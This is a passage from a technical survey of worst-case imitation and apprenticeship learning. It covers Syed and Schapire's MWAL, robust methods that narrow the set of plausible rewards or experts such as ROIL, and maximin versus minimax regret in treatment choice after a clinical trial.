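In this example too, the chosen policy depends only on the difference between the expert's two scores, not on how good the expert is. An expert at (0.5, 0.1) is worse on both features than the one at (0.7, 0.3), but also leads to (0.9, 0.5), with a game value of 0.4. Lowering the expert's scores equally on every feature adds the same amount to every policy's worst-case gain, so the best policy stays the same.

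Now suppose one policy scores (0.9, 0.9), and no policy scores higher on either feature. That policy has the largest possible gain on each feature, so the apprentice chooses it after a demonstration by any weaker expert. If the expert does better on one feature than the other, other policies can tie with it in the worst case. For example, against an expert at (0.8, 0.2), a policy at (0.9, 0.5) also has a smallest gain of 0.1, but it is not better than (0.9, 0.9) under any weighting. Choosing (0.9, 0.9) after every demonstration is a no-data rule, but a harmless one, because an expected-utility maximiser would choose the same policy under every prior.

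Syed and Schapire write that when $v^*$ is positive, their method's policy "to some extent ignores the expert" and exploits what the builders already knew when they chose the features. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, describe $v^*$ as a kind of insurance against bad experts, since it can be large when the expert's own value is small.

### The algorithm

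A linear program could solve the game directly, but its simplest form would need a variable for every deterministic policy, and a problem with only 100 states and 4 actions has $4^{100}$ of them. Syed and Schapire instead adapt the multiplicative-weights method described earlier, applying the same loop to policies and features. Their algorithm is called MWAL (multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning).

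1. Estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded demonstrations.
2. Starting from equal weights, find the best policy for the weighted reward, using any standard planning or reinforcement-learning method.
3. Compute that policy's feature expectations $\mu$, and give each feature $i$ the score $x_i = \big((1-\gamma)(\mu_i - \mu_{E,i}) + 2\big)/4$, which lies between 0 and 1.
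4. Multiply the weight of feature $i$ by $\beta^{x_i}$, where $\beta = 1/(1 + \sqrt{2 \ln k / T})$ is a little below 1, and divide the weights by their total.
5. Repeat from step 2 until there have been $T$ rounds, then return the mixed policy that gives each of the $T$ policies an equal chance.

In the example, the weights start out equal, so the two extreme policies tie. Suppose the apprentice takes (1, 0.4). It beats the expert by 0.3 on the first feature and by 0.1 on the second, so the first feature loses a little more weight and (0.4, 1) becomes the better policy. That policy falls 0.3 short of the expert on the first feature and beats the expert by 0.7 on the second, a difference five times as large and in the other direction. The apprentice then takes (1, 0.4) for four more rounds, which makes the weights equal again. This six-round cycle repeats, with (1, 0.4) in five of the rounds,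 so the average is (0.9, 0.5).

Syed can leave the expert out of step 2 because a baseline never changes the best choice for fixed weights. The demonstrations enter only through the subtraction in step 3. Adding a constant to every component of $\mu_E$ multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels when they are divided by their total. The demonstrations therefore affect the policy only through the $k - 1$ differences between components of $\mu_E$, however many hours are recorded.

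### The guarantee

Let $\psi$ be the policy that MWAL returns. Syed and Schapire prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$V(\psi) \ge V(\pi_E) + v^* - \epsilon,$$

provided that the number of rounds $T$ and the number of demonstrations $m$ satisfy

$$T \ge \frac{9 \ln k}{2(\epsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}, \qquad m \ge \frac{2}{(\epsilon'(1-\gamma))^2} \ln \frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

Here $\epsilon'$ is a third of what remains of $\epsilon$ after subtracting terms for four other errors: imperfect planning, imperfect estimates of feature expectations, demonstrations that stop early, and features that do not quite capture the true reward. The theorem multiplies the last error by $2/(1-\gamma)$, so even a small one can use up much of $\epsilon$. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, an error of 0.01 per step subtracts 0.2 from $\epsilon$.

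Suppose there are three features, $\gamma = 0.9$, the total feature value is at most 10, and the builders accept an error of 1 with 95% confidence. Ignoring the other errors, about 4,450 rounds and 8,600 demonstrations are enough. With a thousand features, the figures rise to roughly 28,000 rounds and 19,000 demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of rounds grows like $k \log k$, rather than $\log k$.

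The more important difference is that the guarantee isn't capped by the expert's performance. But it holds only on average over the initial random choice of policy. In the example, the apprentice has a one-in-six chance of following (0.4, 1) from start to finish, and it then does worse than the expert if only the first feature matters. Syed later showed how to turn any mixed policy into a single policy of equal value that randomises at each state, so the apprentice doesn't commit to one extreme policy for the whole journey.

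### What the expert's choices might reveal

The method does not estimate which weights would explain the expert's behaviour. An expected-utility maximiser would use the same recordings to update her beliefs about the weights. Suppose she thinks the true weights are equally likely to be (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), and that an expert follows a policy of value $V$ with probability proportional to $e^{5V}$. The expert's policy, (0.7, 0.3), is worth 0.66 under the first set of weights and 0.34 under the second. Seeing the expert follow it raises the odds on the first set to $e^{1.6}$, or about five to one, so she chooses (1, 0.4).

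If the first set is right, her policy is worth 0.94 and MWAL's (0.9, 0.5) is worth 0.86. If the second is right, hers is worth 0.46 and MWAL's 0.54. Both policies beat the expert in either case. Her gain from the inference depends on her model of how experts make mistakes, and MWAL doesn't use such a model.

Minimax regret does not use the demonstrations here. Its baseline is the best attainable score on each feature, which is 1 for both, so it selects (0.7, 0.7) whatever the expert did. Maximin with an expert baseline uses more of the data than minimax regret but less than Bayesian updating.

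The baseline also settles one of the two questions of scale raised by Taylor's proposal, which is where to set each feature's zero. Moving the zero shifts the expert's score and the apprentice's by the same amount. The choice of units still matters. If the builders changed the second feature's units so that its values doubled, the apprentice facing the expert at (0.7, 0.3) would move from (0.9, 0.5) to about (0.97, 0.43) in the old units. Syed raises the same worry about measuring a car's speed in kilometres rather than miles per hour.

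Demonstrations can have a second use when the apprentice does not know how its actions affect the world. Syed and Schapire sketch a version that estimates those effects from the expert's recordings, in the situations the expert met often. In the apprentice's model, everything else leads to a "dead state". The recordings therefore provide evidence about the environment, but not about the weights. They also limit the apprentice more than a baseline would, because it cannot plan a better route through situations the expert seldom met.

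### When no expert is available

Removing the expert takes one change to the algorithm, which is to set $\mu_E$ to zero. The apprentice then solves

$$\max_{\psi}\ \min_{w}\ w \cdot \mu(\psi),$$

and the guarantee becomes $V(\psi) \ge v^* - \epsilon$, with $v^*$ now the value of this new game. In the example this gives (0.7, 0.7). Abbeel and Ng's method has no such version, since there would be nothing to match.

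An expert who scores equally on both features leads the apprentice to the same policy as having no expert. The apprentice chooses (0.7, 0.7) whether the expert scores (0.2, 0.2) or (0.6, 0.6). But without an expert, the choice again depends on where each feature's zero is set. If the builders added 0.2 to every score on the second feature, the apprentice would choose (0.8, 0.6) on the old scale, even though the task was the same.

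### Why the signs matter

Ignoring the expert is an advantage when the builders have given every feature the right sign. If more of each feature really is better, a policy that beats the expert on every feature is better under every possible weighting. Learning the expert's exact weights could help the apprentice choose among such policies, but it would not justify going back to copying the expert.

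The advantage disappears if the assumed sign of a weight is wrong. Suppose the second feature is harmful, with true weights (0.2, −0.8). The expert at (0.7, 0.3) is then worth −0.10, and the apprentice at (0.9, 0.5) is worth −0.22. More recordings would not help, because the method always treats a low score on the second feature as a lack of skill, never as a choice. An apprentice with a "no collisions" feature, trained on Abbeel and Ng's demonstration of deliberate crashing, would likewise learn to crash less. That is an improvement only if the builders, rather than the driver, were right about collisions.

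Syed and Schapire advise builders who don't know a feature's sign to include it twice, once as it is and once negated. Any gain on one copy is then an equal loss on the other, so the smaller of the two gains is at most zero. Since $v^*$ is never negative, it must be zero, and the apprentice has to match the expert on that feature. Syed proves this for each feature separately. If both signs are unknown, the apprentice in the example must score exactly (0.7, 0.3), as it would under Abbeel and Ng's method. If only the second sign is unknown, it must score 0.3 on the second feature but can score anything from 0.7 to 1 on the first without changing the worst case.

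So the less the builders know, the more closely the apprentice follows the data. It also follows the data closely if they give every combination of state and action its own feature, even if they know the signs of the weights. Syed and colleagues point out that the apprentice then has essentially no information about which policies are better. The total discounted number of visits is fixed, so a policy can visit some combinations more only by visiting others less. To avoid a loss on any combination, the apprentice must copy the expert's visits exactly.

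Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, found a drawback of matching a demonstrator's feature counts. They used a small grid of red and white cells and one demonstration that avoided the red cells but did not show how bad they were. They compared their own method, which uses a posterior over rewards, with a worst-case method from Syed and colleagues that penalised the largest deviation from the demonstrator's counts. The worst-case policy always avoided red cells. It was also optimised to reproduce the demonstrator's counts exactly, even from starting points where the demonstrator had never been, so it often wandered instead of heading for the exit.

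### The highway experiment

Syed and Schapire compared MWAL with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm in a driving simulator with random traffic on a three-lane highway. They used three features. The collision feature was 0 during contact with another car, the off-road feature was 0 on the grass, and both were otherwise 1/2. The speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for slow, medium or fast. A "fast" expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. A "bad" expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and went off the road on purpose.

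| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection algorithm copied both experts, and MWAL improved on both. The demonstrations still mattered, since MWAL drove fast after watching the fast expert and at medium speed otherwise. It had no evidence that the fast expert was right to value speed over safety. But driving any slower would have meant doing worse than the expert if only speed counted, so the apprentice drove fast and had a collision every two seconds. A cautious rule can produce this odd result because the baseline protects the apprentice only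 from doing worse than the expert, not from harm.

The method does best with the bad expert. If the simulator takes ten steps a second, as Abbeel and Ng's does, careful driving at medium speed beats the expert by about 0.25 per step on speed, 0.4 on staying on the road and 0.11 on collisions. Because all three gains are positive, the policy is better than the expert under any weights the builders allow. MWAL found the same policy without any expert.

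The explanation is different for the fast expert, which already drove at top speed. No policy could beat it on speed, so the game value was zero. The theorem therefore guaranteed only that MWAL would do about as well as the expert, and an exact copy of the expert would also have been a maximin policy. MWAL exceeded the guarantee by halving the collisions. The test without an expert has a similar tie, because careful driving has a worst score of 1/2 at either slow or medium speed.

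Syed and colleagues found that how an algorithm breaks these ties matters. They wrote the same maximin problem as a more compact linear program, whose variables count visits to states and actions. It maximises a number $B$ that may not exceed the apprentice's gain on any feature, and the expert appears in it only as $k$ constants. The program was much faster than MWAL, taking 589 seconds on their largest grid compared with at least 1,470 for MWAL. In the driving simulator they then tried three experts, each perfect on one feature and mediocre on the other two, and evaluated the learned policies under 10,000 random sets of weights.

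| Expert's strong point | Expert's average value | Linear program | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

The two methods have the same guarantee, and both only equalled the expert when the true reward depended solely on the expert's strong point. With random weights, MWAL did better every time. The two-feature example suggests why. Against an expert at (0.9, 0.1), the apprentice can gain at most 0.1 on the first feature, so (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.4) have the same worst-case gain. A linear program may return either. MWAL always leaves some weight on the second feature, so (1, 0.4) scores higher in its planning step.

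Syed offers a more general explanation. Under certain conditions, multiplicative weights leads to a policy that raises the smallest gain as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Syed only speculates that this explains the experiment, but it fits the pattern. It would also mean that much of MWAL's advantage over its experts came from a refinement of maximin, since copying the expert would have satisfied plain maximin.

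### Many demonstrations, one average

Because the baseline is an average, the apprentice can beat it and still do worse than some of the demonstrations on a feature. Two recordings with scores of (1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5) average (0.7, 0.3), so MWAL's target is again (0.9, 0.5), which is worse than the first recording on the first feature. If the recordings came from two people with different standards, the first person might well find the result unacceptable.

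Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, make this criticism of Syed and Schapire's approach and try to beat each demonstration on every feature. Their features are costs, so lower is better. For feature $k$, a learner with cost $f_k$ facing a demonstration with cost $\tilde f_k$ has a penalty of

$$\max\big(0,\ \alpha_k (f_k - \tilde f_k) + 1\big),$$

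where $\alpha_k$ sets the margin by which the learner should win. If the penalties reach zero on every feature, the learner's behaviour costs less than the demonstration under any non-negative weights. This can be impossible for all the demonstrations at once. In the two-feature example, matching both recordings would take (1, 0.5), which sums to more than 1.4, so the method settles for the smallest total penalty.

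Unlike MWAL, which uses only the average of the demonstrations, the penalty uses them individually, though it ignores some. Once the learner beats a demonstration by a margin of $1/\alpha_k$ on some feature, a small change in that demonstration's score no longer affects the penalty. Shah and colleagues call the demonstrations that still affect it "support demonstrations". They intend this as a way to learn from the best demonstrations without first identifying the bad ones.

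## Making demonstrations count: mentors and plausible rewards

Syed and Schapire's apprenticeship learning algorithm uses an expert's demonstrations only to set a baseline. Other methods use demonstrations to narrow down the possible weightings, or the possible experts, before taking the worst case. Even so, this narrowing sometimes doesn't change what the learner does.

### A mentor who is absent at test time

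Agarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Multi-objective Learning with Mentor Feedback*, keep the baseline, here a mentor's actions, but show it to the learner only during training. Each action has several objectives, all of which the learner wants to maximise. At test time, the learner has to improve on the mentor's unseen actions as much as possible across all the objectives.

Regret here is how far the learner falls short of the best possible improvement. Their algorithm's regret shrinks to zero, and they show that no better bound on it is possible. The bound does not depend on the number of actions and grows only with the logarithm of the number of objectives, so going from ten objectives to a hundred doubles it.

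A learner that ignored its mentor could do badly by this standard. In the previous section's two-feature example, where each score is at most 1 and the two sum to at most 1.4, it would choose (0.7, 0.7). If the mentor scored (0.7, 0.3), that choice would gain nothing on the first feature, while (0.9, 0.5) would gain 0.2 on both. However, the training data help only if the mentor behaves similarly at test time, and a learner that improves on a poor mentor may still do poorly.

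### Ruling out weightings

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, drop the baseline and treat the demonstration as evidence about the reward. They assume that the expert's policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best possible value under the true weights. A weighting $w$ is then plausible if

$$w \cdot \mu_E \;\ge\; w \cdot \mu(\pi) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every policy } \pi,$$

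where $\mu$ again stands for a policy's expected feature totals. The learner picks the policy with the highest value under the worst plausible weighting.

In their example, the top route scores 100 on the first objective and 70 on the second, and the bottom route scores 90 on both. The expert takes the top route. Syed and Schapire's apprentice would copy the expert, because the bottom route does worse if only the first objective counts. Huang and colleagues set $\epsilon = 25$. The top route is never more than 20 below the bottom one, so every weighting is plausible. Maximin therefore takes the bottom route for its guarantee of 90, as it would have without the demonstration.

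Reducing $\epsilon$ doesn't stop maximin from taking the bottom route as long as $\epsilon$ stays above zero. If the first objective has weight $w$, the top route is worth $70 + 30w$, and the weighting is plausible when $w \ge (20 - \epsilon)/30$. With $\epsilon = 2$, the demonstration rules out every $w$ below 0.6, but the top route is worth only 88 at $w = 0.6$, so maximin still takes the bottom route. Any positive $\epsilon$ leaves some plausible weighting that makes the top route worth less than 90. Other decision rules respond differently to the same evidence.

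| Rule | Choice when $\epsilon = 25$ | Choice when $\epsilon = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin with the expert as baseline | Top | Top |
| Maximin over plausible weightings | Bottom | Bottom |
| Minimax regret over plausible weightings | Top with probability 1/3 | Top with probability 5/6 |
| Expected utility, uniform prior over plausible weightings | Bottom | Top |

The expected-utility rule switches because the average value of $w$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which makes the top route worth 94.

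The minimax theorem explains why the maximin choice doesn't change. If a least-favourable weighting is still plausible after the demonstration, the value of the game stays the same, and the original maximin policy still guarantees it. A demonstration can therefore overturn the original choice only if it rules out every least-favourable weighting. In the routes example, any $w$ up to 2/3 is least favourable, since the best route is then worth exactly 90. The expert's route is also worth 90 at $w = 2/3$, so the demonstration cannot rule out that weighting.

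The two-feature example shows both outcomes. Its least-favourable weighting is (1/2, 1/2). For an expert at (0.7, 0.3) and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the first weight can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75. This range includes 1/2, so the learner chooses (0.7, 0.7), as it would with no expert. The baseline method, which uses the recordings more crudely, chose (0.9, 0.5), so the recordings had more effect on it here. For a more lopsided expert at (0.9, 0.1) and $\epsilon = 0.15$, the first weight must be at least 0.75, which rules out the least-favourable weighting, and the learner switches to (1, 0.4).

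That switch is a mistake if the expert was not as good as the builders assumed. Suppose the true weights are (0.1, 0.9). The expert at (0.9, 0.1) is worth 0.18, far below the best possible 0.94, but the learner treats its behaviour as near-optimal and so rules out the true weights. The learner's policy is worth 0.46, compared with 0.7 for the policy it would have chosen without any demonstration. If the builders set $\epsilon$ below 0.2 for the expert at (0.7, 0.3), no weighting is plausible, so they can at least tell that something is wrong.

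Dropping the baseline also makes the choice depend again on where each objective's zero is set. If we subtract 30 from both routes' payoffs under the first objective, the payoffs become (70, 70) and (60, 90), and maximin selects the top route. The subtraction doesn't change which weightings are plausible, because the test only compares policies with each other.

The test also depends on the scale of the weights. In the routes example the weights sum to one, but the general method lets each weight lie anywhere between −1 and 1, with no fixed total. Halving all the weights halves the expert's shortfall, so any weighting passes the test if it is scaled down enough. The lecture notes *Imitation Learning as Game-Solving* (Swamy, Wang and colleagues, 2025) give the extreme case of a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The demonstration therefore doesn't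 rule out an implausible weighting, but limits how large its weights can be. Huang and colleagues also suggest a test that avoids this problem by requiring the expert to earn at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of the best possible reward, provided that reward is positive.

### Finding the worst plausible weighting

The definition of a plausible weighting contains one inequality for every policy, far too many to list. But the learner can check a single weighting by finding the best policy for it and comparing that policy with the expert's. If the expert's policy falls short by more than $\epsilon$, the inequality for that best policy rules the weighting out.

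The ellipsoid method, an optimisation technique that needs only this kind of check, finds the exact maximin policy in polynomial time. It is slow in practice, so Huang and colleagues also give an approximate algorithm based on "follow the perturbed leader". In each round, the learner adds up the weightings its opponent has chosen so far, adds some random noise and finds the best policy for the total. The opponent picks the plausible weighting that is worst for the learner's past policies, also with some noise. After $T$ rounds, the learner mixes its policies equally. With probability at least $1 - 2\xi$, the result is within

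$$\frac{k^2\big(6 + 4\sqrt{\ln (1/\xi)}\big)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

of the maximin value, where $k$ is the number of features. Doubling the number of features can therefore require sixteen times as many rounds for the same accuracy, whereas the number of rounds in Syed and Schapire's bound grows only with $\ln k$. Multiplicative weights would be a poor substitute here, because it would need a separate weight for every corner of the plausible set, and there can be exponentially many corners.

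### New terrain and a second expert

Huang and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds where each cell has a type of terrain. The expert operated in a 10-by-10 grid with four terrain types, and $\epsilon$ was 0.5. The learner then had to reach a goal in a 50-by-50 grid that also contained a fifth type. It avoided the fifth type completely and otherwise favoured the same terrain as the expert. A comparison agent, which had the expert's rewards for the first four types and a random reward for the fifth, was less safe.

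So the demonstration affected the learner's choices among familiar types of terrain, but it provided no evidence about the unfamiliar fifth type, and there the learner chose according to the worst case. It would have avoided the fifth terrain just as carefully if that terrain had been the best of the five. The builders may well want such caution in this setting, but the result doesn't show that the learner had inferred which terrain was dangerous.

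Their second experiment used CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They added a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow block to the right, without telling the agent what either would do. One expert had faced only the blue block and kept to the right. After learning from this expert, the agent stayed in a narrow range slightly right of centre, away from both blocks. A second expert had faced only the yellow block and also moved to the right, past it. After learning from both experts, the agent ranged further to the right, because the second demonstration ruled out the rewards that made the yellow block harmful enough to avoid.

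Each expert can have a different environment and a different $\epsilon$, as long as all the experts share the same true weights. A weighting must pass every expert's test, whereas Syed and Schapire's method averages the experts. The method can still fail when the experts disagree. In the two-feature example, no weighting passes both tests if one expert scores (0.9, 0.1), another scores (0.1, 0.9), and $\epsilon$ is 0.15 for both.

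### Plausible experts instead of plausible weights

Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *ROIL*, use demonstrations to narrow down what the expert's policy could be. Their method, short for Robust Offline Imitation Learning, starts from a list of states and the actions the expert took in them. A policy is plausible if it takes the recorded action in every recorded state. In the remaining states it can do anything. If $\Pi(D)$ is the set of plausible policies, $R$ the set of possible rewards and $V(\pi, r)$ the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$, the method solves

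$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi(D)}\ \max_{\pi_E \in \Pi(D)}\ \max_{r \in R}\ \big[\,V(\pi_E, r) - V(\pi, r)\,\big].$$

This is worst-case regret relative to a plausible expert. The learner too must take the recorded actions, so the data bind it directly.

The rewards are weighted sums of features, with weights of either sign whose absolute values sum to at most one. For a given learner, the worst weights always put everything on a single feature, positive or negative, so $k$ features give only $2k$ cases. For each case, the algorithm finds the plausible expert who would do best, and one linear program then finds the policy with the smallest worst regret. In a plot with two features as axes, this policy sits at the centre of the smallest square that contains all the plausible experts. (In geometry this is a Chebyshev center.)

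### Every state shown, and still the wrong policy

Doko and colleagues prove that two earlier worst-case methods can fail to recover the expert's policy even after a demonstration in every state. One is the linear program of Syed and colleagues, with both positive and negative weights allowed. The other is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), in which the learner tries to make its behaviour statistically indistinguishable from the expert's. Both methods match the expert's visit counts, which are the discounted number of times the expert takes each action in each state. The proof uses a two-state world, and a version with round numbers shows why the methods fail.

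An agent in the first of two states can stay there or move permanently to the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted visits in each journey total 10. Nine in ten journeys start in the first state, and the expert always stays there. The expert's expected discounted visits are therefore 9 to the first state and 1 to the second.

Suppose the recordings contain one example from each state. Both show the right action, but together they suggest that the expert visits each state 5 times. The expert's true policy misses these counts by 4. A policy that leaves the first state with a probability of about 7% at each step stays on 5 visits, leaves on 0.4 and makes 4.6 visits to the second state. Its largest error is 0.4, the smallest any policy can achieve. The linear program therefore selects a policy that sometimes leaves the first state, though the only recording from that state shows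 the expert staying. If each step in the first state is worth 1, the expert earns 9 and the learner earns 5.4.

A million more recordings in the same proportions would not help. The method uses them only as a baseline, and the baseline is wrong because whoever collected the recordings chose the states evenly. A baseline could easily be wrong in practice too, for instance when a teacher concentrates on difficult situations.

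ROIL achieves zero regret in this example once the recordings cover every state, because only the expert's policy is then plausible. Behavioural cloning, which simply imitates the recorded actions, would do so too. The proof is therefore better evidence against matching visit counts than for the particular worst case ROIL uses.

### What ROIL leaves out

Taking the worst case over plausible experts should help when the recordings miss some states, but ROIL can ignore useful data in that situation. In a second example from Doko and colleagues, one action from the starting state leads to a good state, worth 1 per step, and the other leads to a bad state, worth −1 per step. The expert goes to the good state, and all the recordings come from there, so none shows the first choice.

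Anyone looking at these recordings would guess that the expert chose to go to the good state, but ROIL ignores how often each state appears, so experts who go either way remain plausible. ROIL also allows the reward to have the opposite sign, so it chooses each action half the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert earns 9 and ROIL earns 0 on average. Matching visit counts solves this problem. Knowing the sign of the reward would too, because ROIL would then go to the good state even without recordings.

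Doko and colleagues suggest restoring the visit counts when they are trustworthy, by keeping only plausible experts whose feature totals are within $\epsilon$ of the recorded totals. The learner's regret relative to the true expert is then at most the largest error in the recorded totals plus $\epsilon$. This would fix the second example, but in the first it would leave no plausible expert unless $\epsilon$ were at least 4, because the true policy is that far from the misleading counts. Builders have to know how the data were collected before they can decide which parts to use.

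A different extension, ROIL-P, also narrows the set of rewards. It samples weightings at random and keeps the 10% under which the recorded expert comes closest to optimal. This resembles the test used by Huang and colleagues, but the learner then minimises regret rather than maximising its lowest payoff. In the routes example, a learner that minimised regret took the top route five times in six, while one that maximised its lowest payoff never took it.

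The experiments compared these methods in a simple driving simulator and on a 40-by-40 grid, using up to 10,000 samples and averaging over 10 runs. One test used data from the expert's own journeys, and the other used states reached by random movements, with the expert supplying the right action for each. The linear program did very well on the expert's journeys but poorly on the random states, where more samples did not necessarily improve its estimate of the expert's visits. ROIL worked well on both kinds of data, but it was quite conservative when there were few samples. ROIL-P was less conservative and performed significantly better.

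The expert in these tests was optimal, which suits ROIL-P. Basic ROIL needs only a consistent expert, but it must copy that expert's mistakes. Trained on the "bad" driver from the previous section, it would hit other cars wherever the driver did so in the recordings. An expert who takes different actions in the same state is also a problem, because no policy can always take both. For such experts, Doko and colleagues require the learner's action frequencies to be close to the recorded ones, rather than requiring an exact match.

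### Several right answers, or a prior belief

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Li, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to language models. It studies questions that have several acceptable answers when the training data show only one for each. This is the situation in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from expert-written answers. Earlier work assumes that the demonstrator's way of choosing answers is simple enough to learn, which justifies fitting a model that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible.

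*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* instead assumes a limited set of reward models, each of which specifies the correct answers to every question. The number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the set's size. Fitting the most probable answers can fail under this assumption, and the paper proposes a method closer to Syed and Schapire's.

If the demonstrator is always right, each recorded answer rules out every reward model that would mark it wrong. Suppose two models remain, and on a new question one marks A and B correct while the other marks B and C correct. Maximin chooses B, which is correct under both, even if no demonstrator ever gave that answer. Maximin generalises well from the data here, but it relies heavily on the demonstrator, because a single wrong answer in the training data can rule out the true reward model.

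Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, note that learning the whole set of plausible rewards becomes infeasible in large environments, because the amount of data required grows steeply with the number of states. They add a term to the worst-case problem that keeps the learned costs close to a prior belief about the costs the expert is trying to minimise. The expert need not be optimal. Without the extra term, their method reduces to the usual game with the expert as baseline.

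A stronger prior does not necessarily make better use of the demonstrations. If the extra term were strong enough to hold the costs at the prior belief, the learner would find the best policy for those costs. The demonstrations would serve only as a baseline and would not affect the choice, so no number of them could correct an error in the prior belief.

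## Choosing between a new treatment and the status quo after a trial

People first complained that maximin ignores data in the context of statistical experiments, long before anyone trained machines from demonstrations. The problem is clearest when a planner has the results of a trial and must decide whether to adopt a new treatment or keep the existing one. Each possible state of the world, such as a pair of cure rates for the two treatments, counts as one objective. A decision rule gives the probability of adopting the new treatment after each possible trial result.

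In 1950 Abraham Wald, who founded this theory of decisions, proposed the minimax rule (maximin for losses) for experimenters who have no prior or do not know it. Leonard Savage objected a year later that the rule is "ultrapessimistic" and can imply that "no amount of relevant experimentation should deter the actor" from behaving as if completely ignorant (quoted in Manski 2019, *Econometrics for Decision Making*). Savage did not work out the argument, but Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, did so for randomised trials and developed minimax regret as the alternative.

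### Why maximin keeps the status quo

Suppose the planner knows how well the existing treatment works, and set its payoff to 0. The new treatment's payoff in state $i$ is $u_i$, which is positive in some states and negative in others. If a decision rule adopts the new treatment with probability $\delta(x)$ after trial result $x$, its expected payoff in state $i$ is

$$U_i(\delta) = u_i \sum_x P_i(x)\,\delta(x).$$

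Suppose the treatment is harmful in state $i$, so $u_i < 0$, and every trial result has some chance of occurring there. A rule that adopts the treatment after at least one result has a positive probability of adopting it in that state, so its expected payoff there is negative. Never adopting earns 0 in every state, so it is the only maximin rule. A larger trial would not change this.

Suppose the existing treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures either 40% or 80%. The planner gives the new treatment to 100 patients and considers a plan to adopt it if more than 60 recover. If the true cure rate is 40%, more than 60 will recover in only about one trial in 55,000, so the plan loses an expected two cures per million patients. If the true rate is 80%, the planner will almost always adopt the new treatment, gaining 30 cures per hundred patients. Maximin rejects the plan despite this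 possible gain, because the plan does slightly worse than the existing treatment if the true rate is 40%.

Under the expected-utility rule with even prior odds, the planner adopts the new treatment after 61 or more recoveries, as in the plan just described. A planner who starts out 99% sure that the new treatment is worse needs only 64 recoveries to adopt it. But the least-favourable prior assigns probability 1 to the new treatment being worse, so the trial has no effect on the maximin decision, as was the case with the signal that was right 99.9% of the time.

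### A more general theorem

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* extends the result to cases where the status quo's payoff is also uncertain. Let $W(0,\theta)$ be the payoff of the status quo in state $\theta$ and $W(1,\theta)$ the payoff of the new policy. The theorem assumes that the status quo is at least as good as the new policy in some state, and that

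$$\inf_{\theta} W(0,\theta) \;=\; \inf_{\theta:\, W(1,\theta) \le W(0,\theta)} W(0,\theta).$$

Here "inf" means the lowest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no lowest. The condition holds when the status quo can do just as badly in states where switching would not help as it can in any state. Never adopting the new treatment is then a maximin rule.

The proof uses the states where switching does not help. In those states, adopting the new policy cannot raise the payoff above $W(0,\theta)$, so no decision rule can guarantee more than the right-hand side of the equation. Never adopting guarantees the left-hand side, which equals the right-hand side.

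In Manski's case the status quo has the same payoff in every state, so the condition holds. This proof doesn't need the paper's assumption that the data are normally distributed. It shows only that never adopting the new treatment is *a* maximin rule, and other rules may tie with it. A perfectly accurate trial would produce such a tie, as a perfect signal did earlier.

The condition fails if the status quo does worst exactly when the new treatment would help. Suppose an existing drug cures 50% of patients with an old strain of a disease but only 10% with a new strain, while a new drug cures 20% and 40%, respectively. Without data, maximin adopts the new drug with probability 2/3, which guarantees a cure rate of 30%. If a laboratory test identifies the strain correctly 90% of the time, following the test guarantees 37%. The maximin plan guarantees 38% by also using the new drug one time in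 three when the test indicates the old strain. So maximin does use data about treatments when neither treatment is a safe choice.

### When both treatments could fail completely

If the planner knows neither cure rate, maximin usually gives no advice. Suppose each rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Both treatments might cure no one, so every decision rule has a worst-case cure rate of 0. Every rule is therefore maximin, including one that picks whichever treatment did worse in the trial. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* describes this as the typical result when both options can be arbitrarily bad. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, call the criterion "often uninformative" for the same reason.

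A planner could break the tie by following the trial, but the maximin rule gives no reason to do so. A little background knowledge can also break the tie, and the trial then has no effect on the decision. Suppose the existing treatment cures at least 30% of patients, the new one cures at least 20%, and any combination of rates at or above these minimums is possible. Maximin then never adopts the new treatment, because the existing one has the higher minimum. If the minimums were reversed, it would always adopt the new treatment.

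### Minimax regret in an ordinary trial

Under minimax regret, the state where both treatments fail does not affect the decision, because no choice could have done better there. In the example with 100 patients, never adopting the new treatment has a largest regret of 0.3, because it misses 30 cures per hundred if the new treatment is the good one. Adopting it only if more than 60 patients recover has a largest regret of less than 0.000002.

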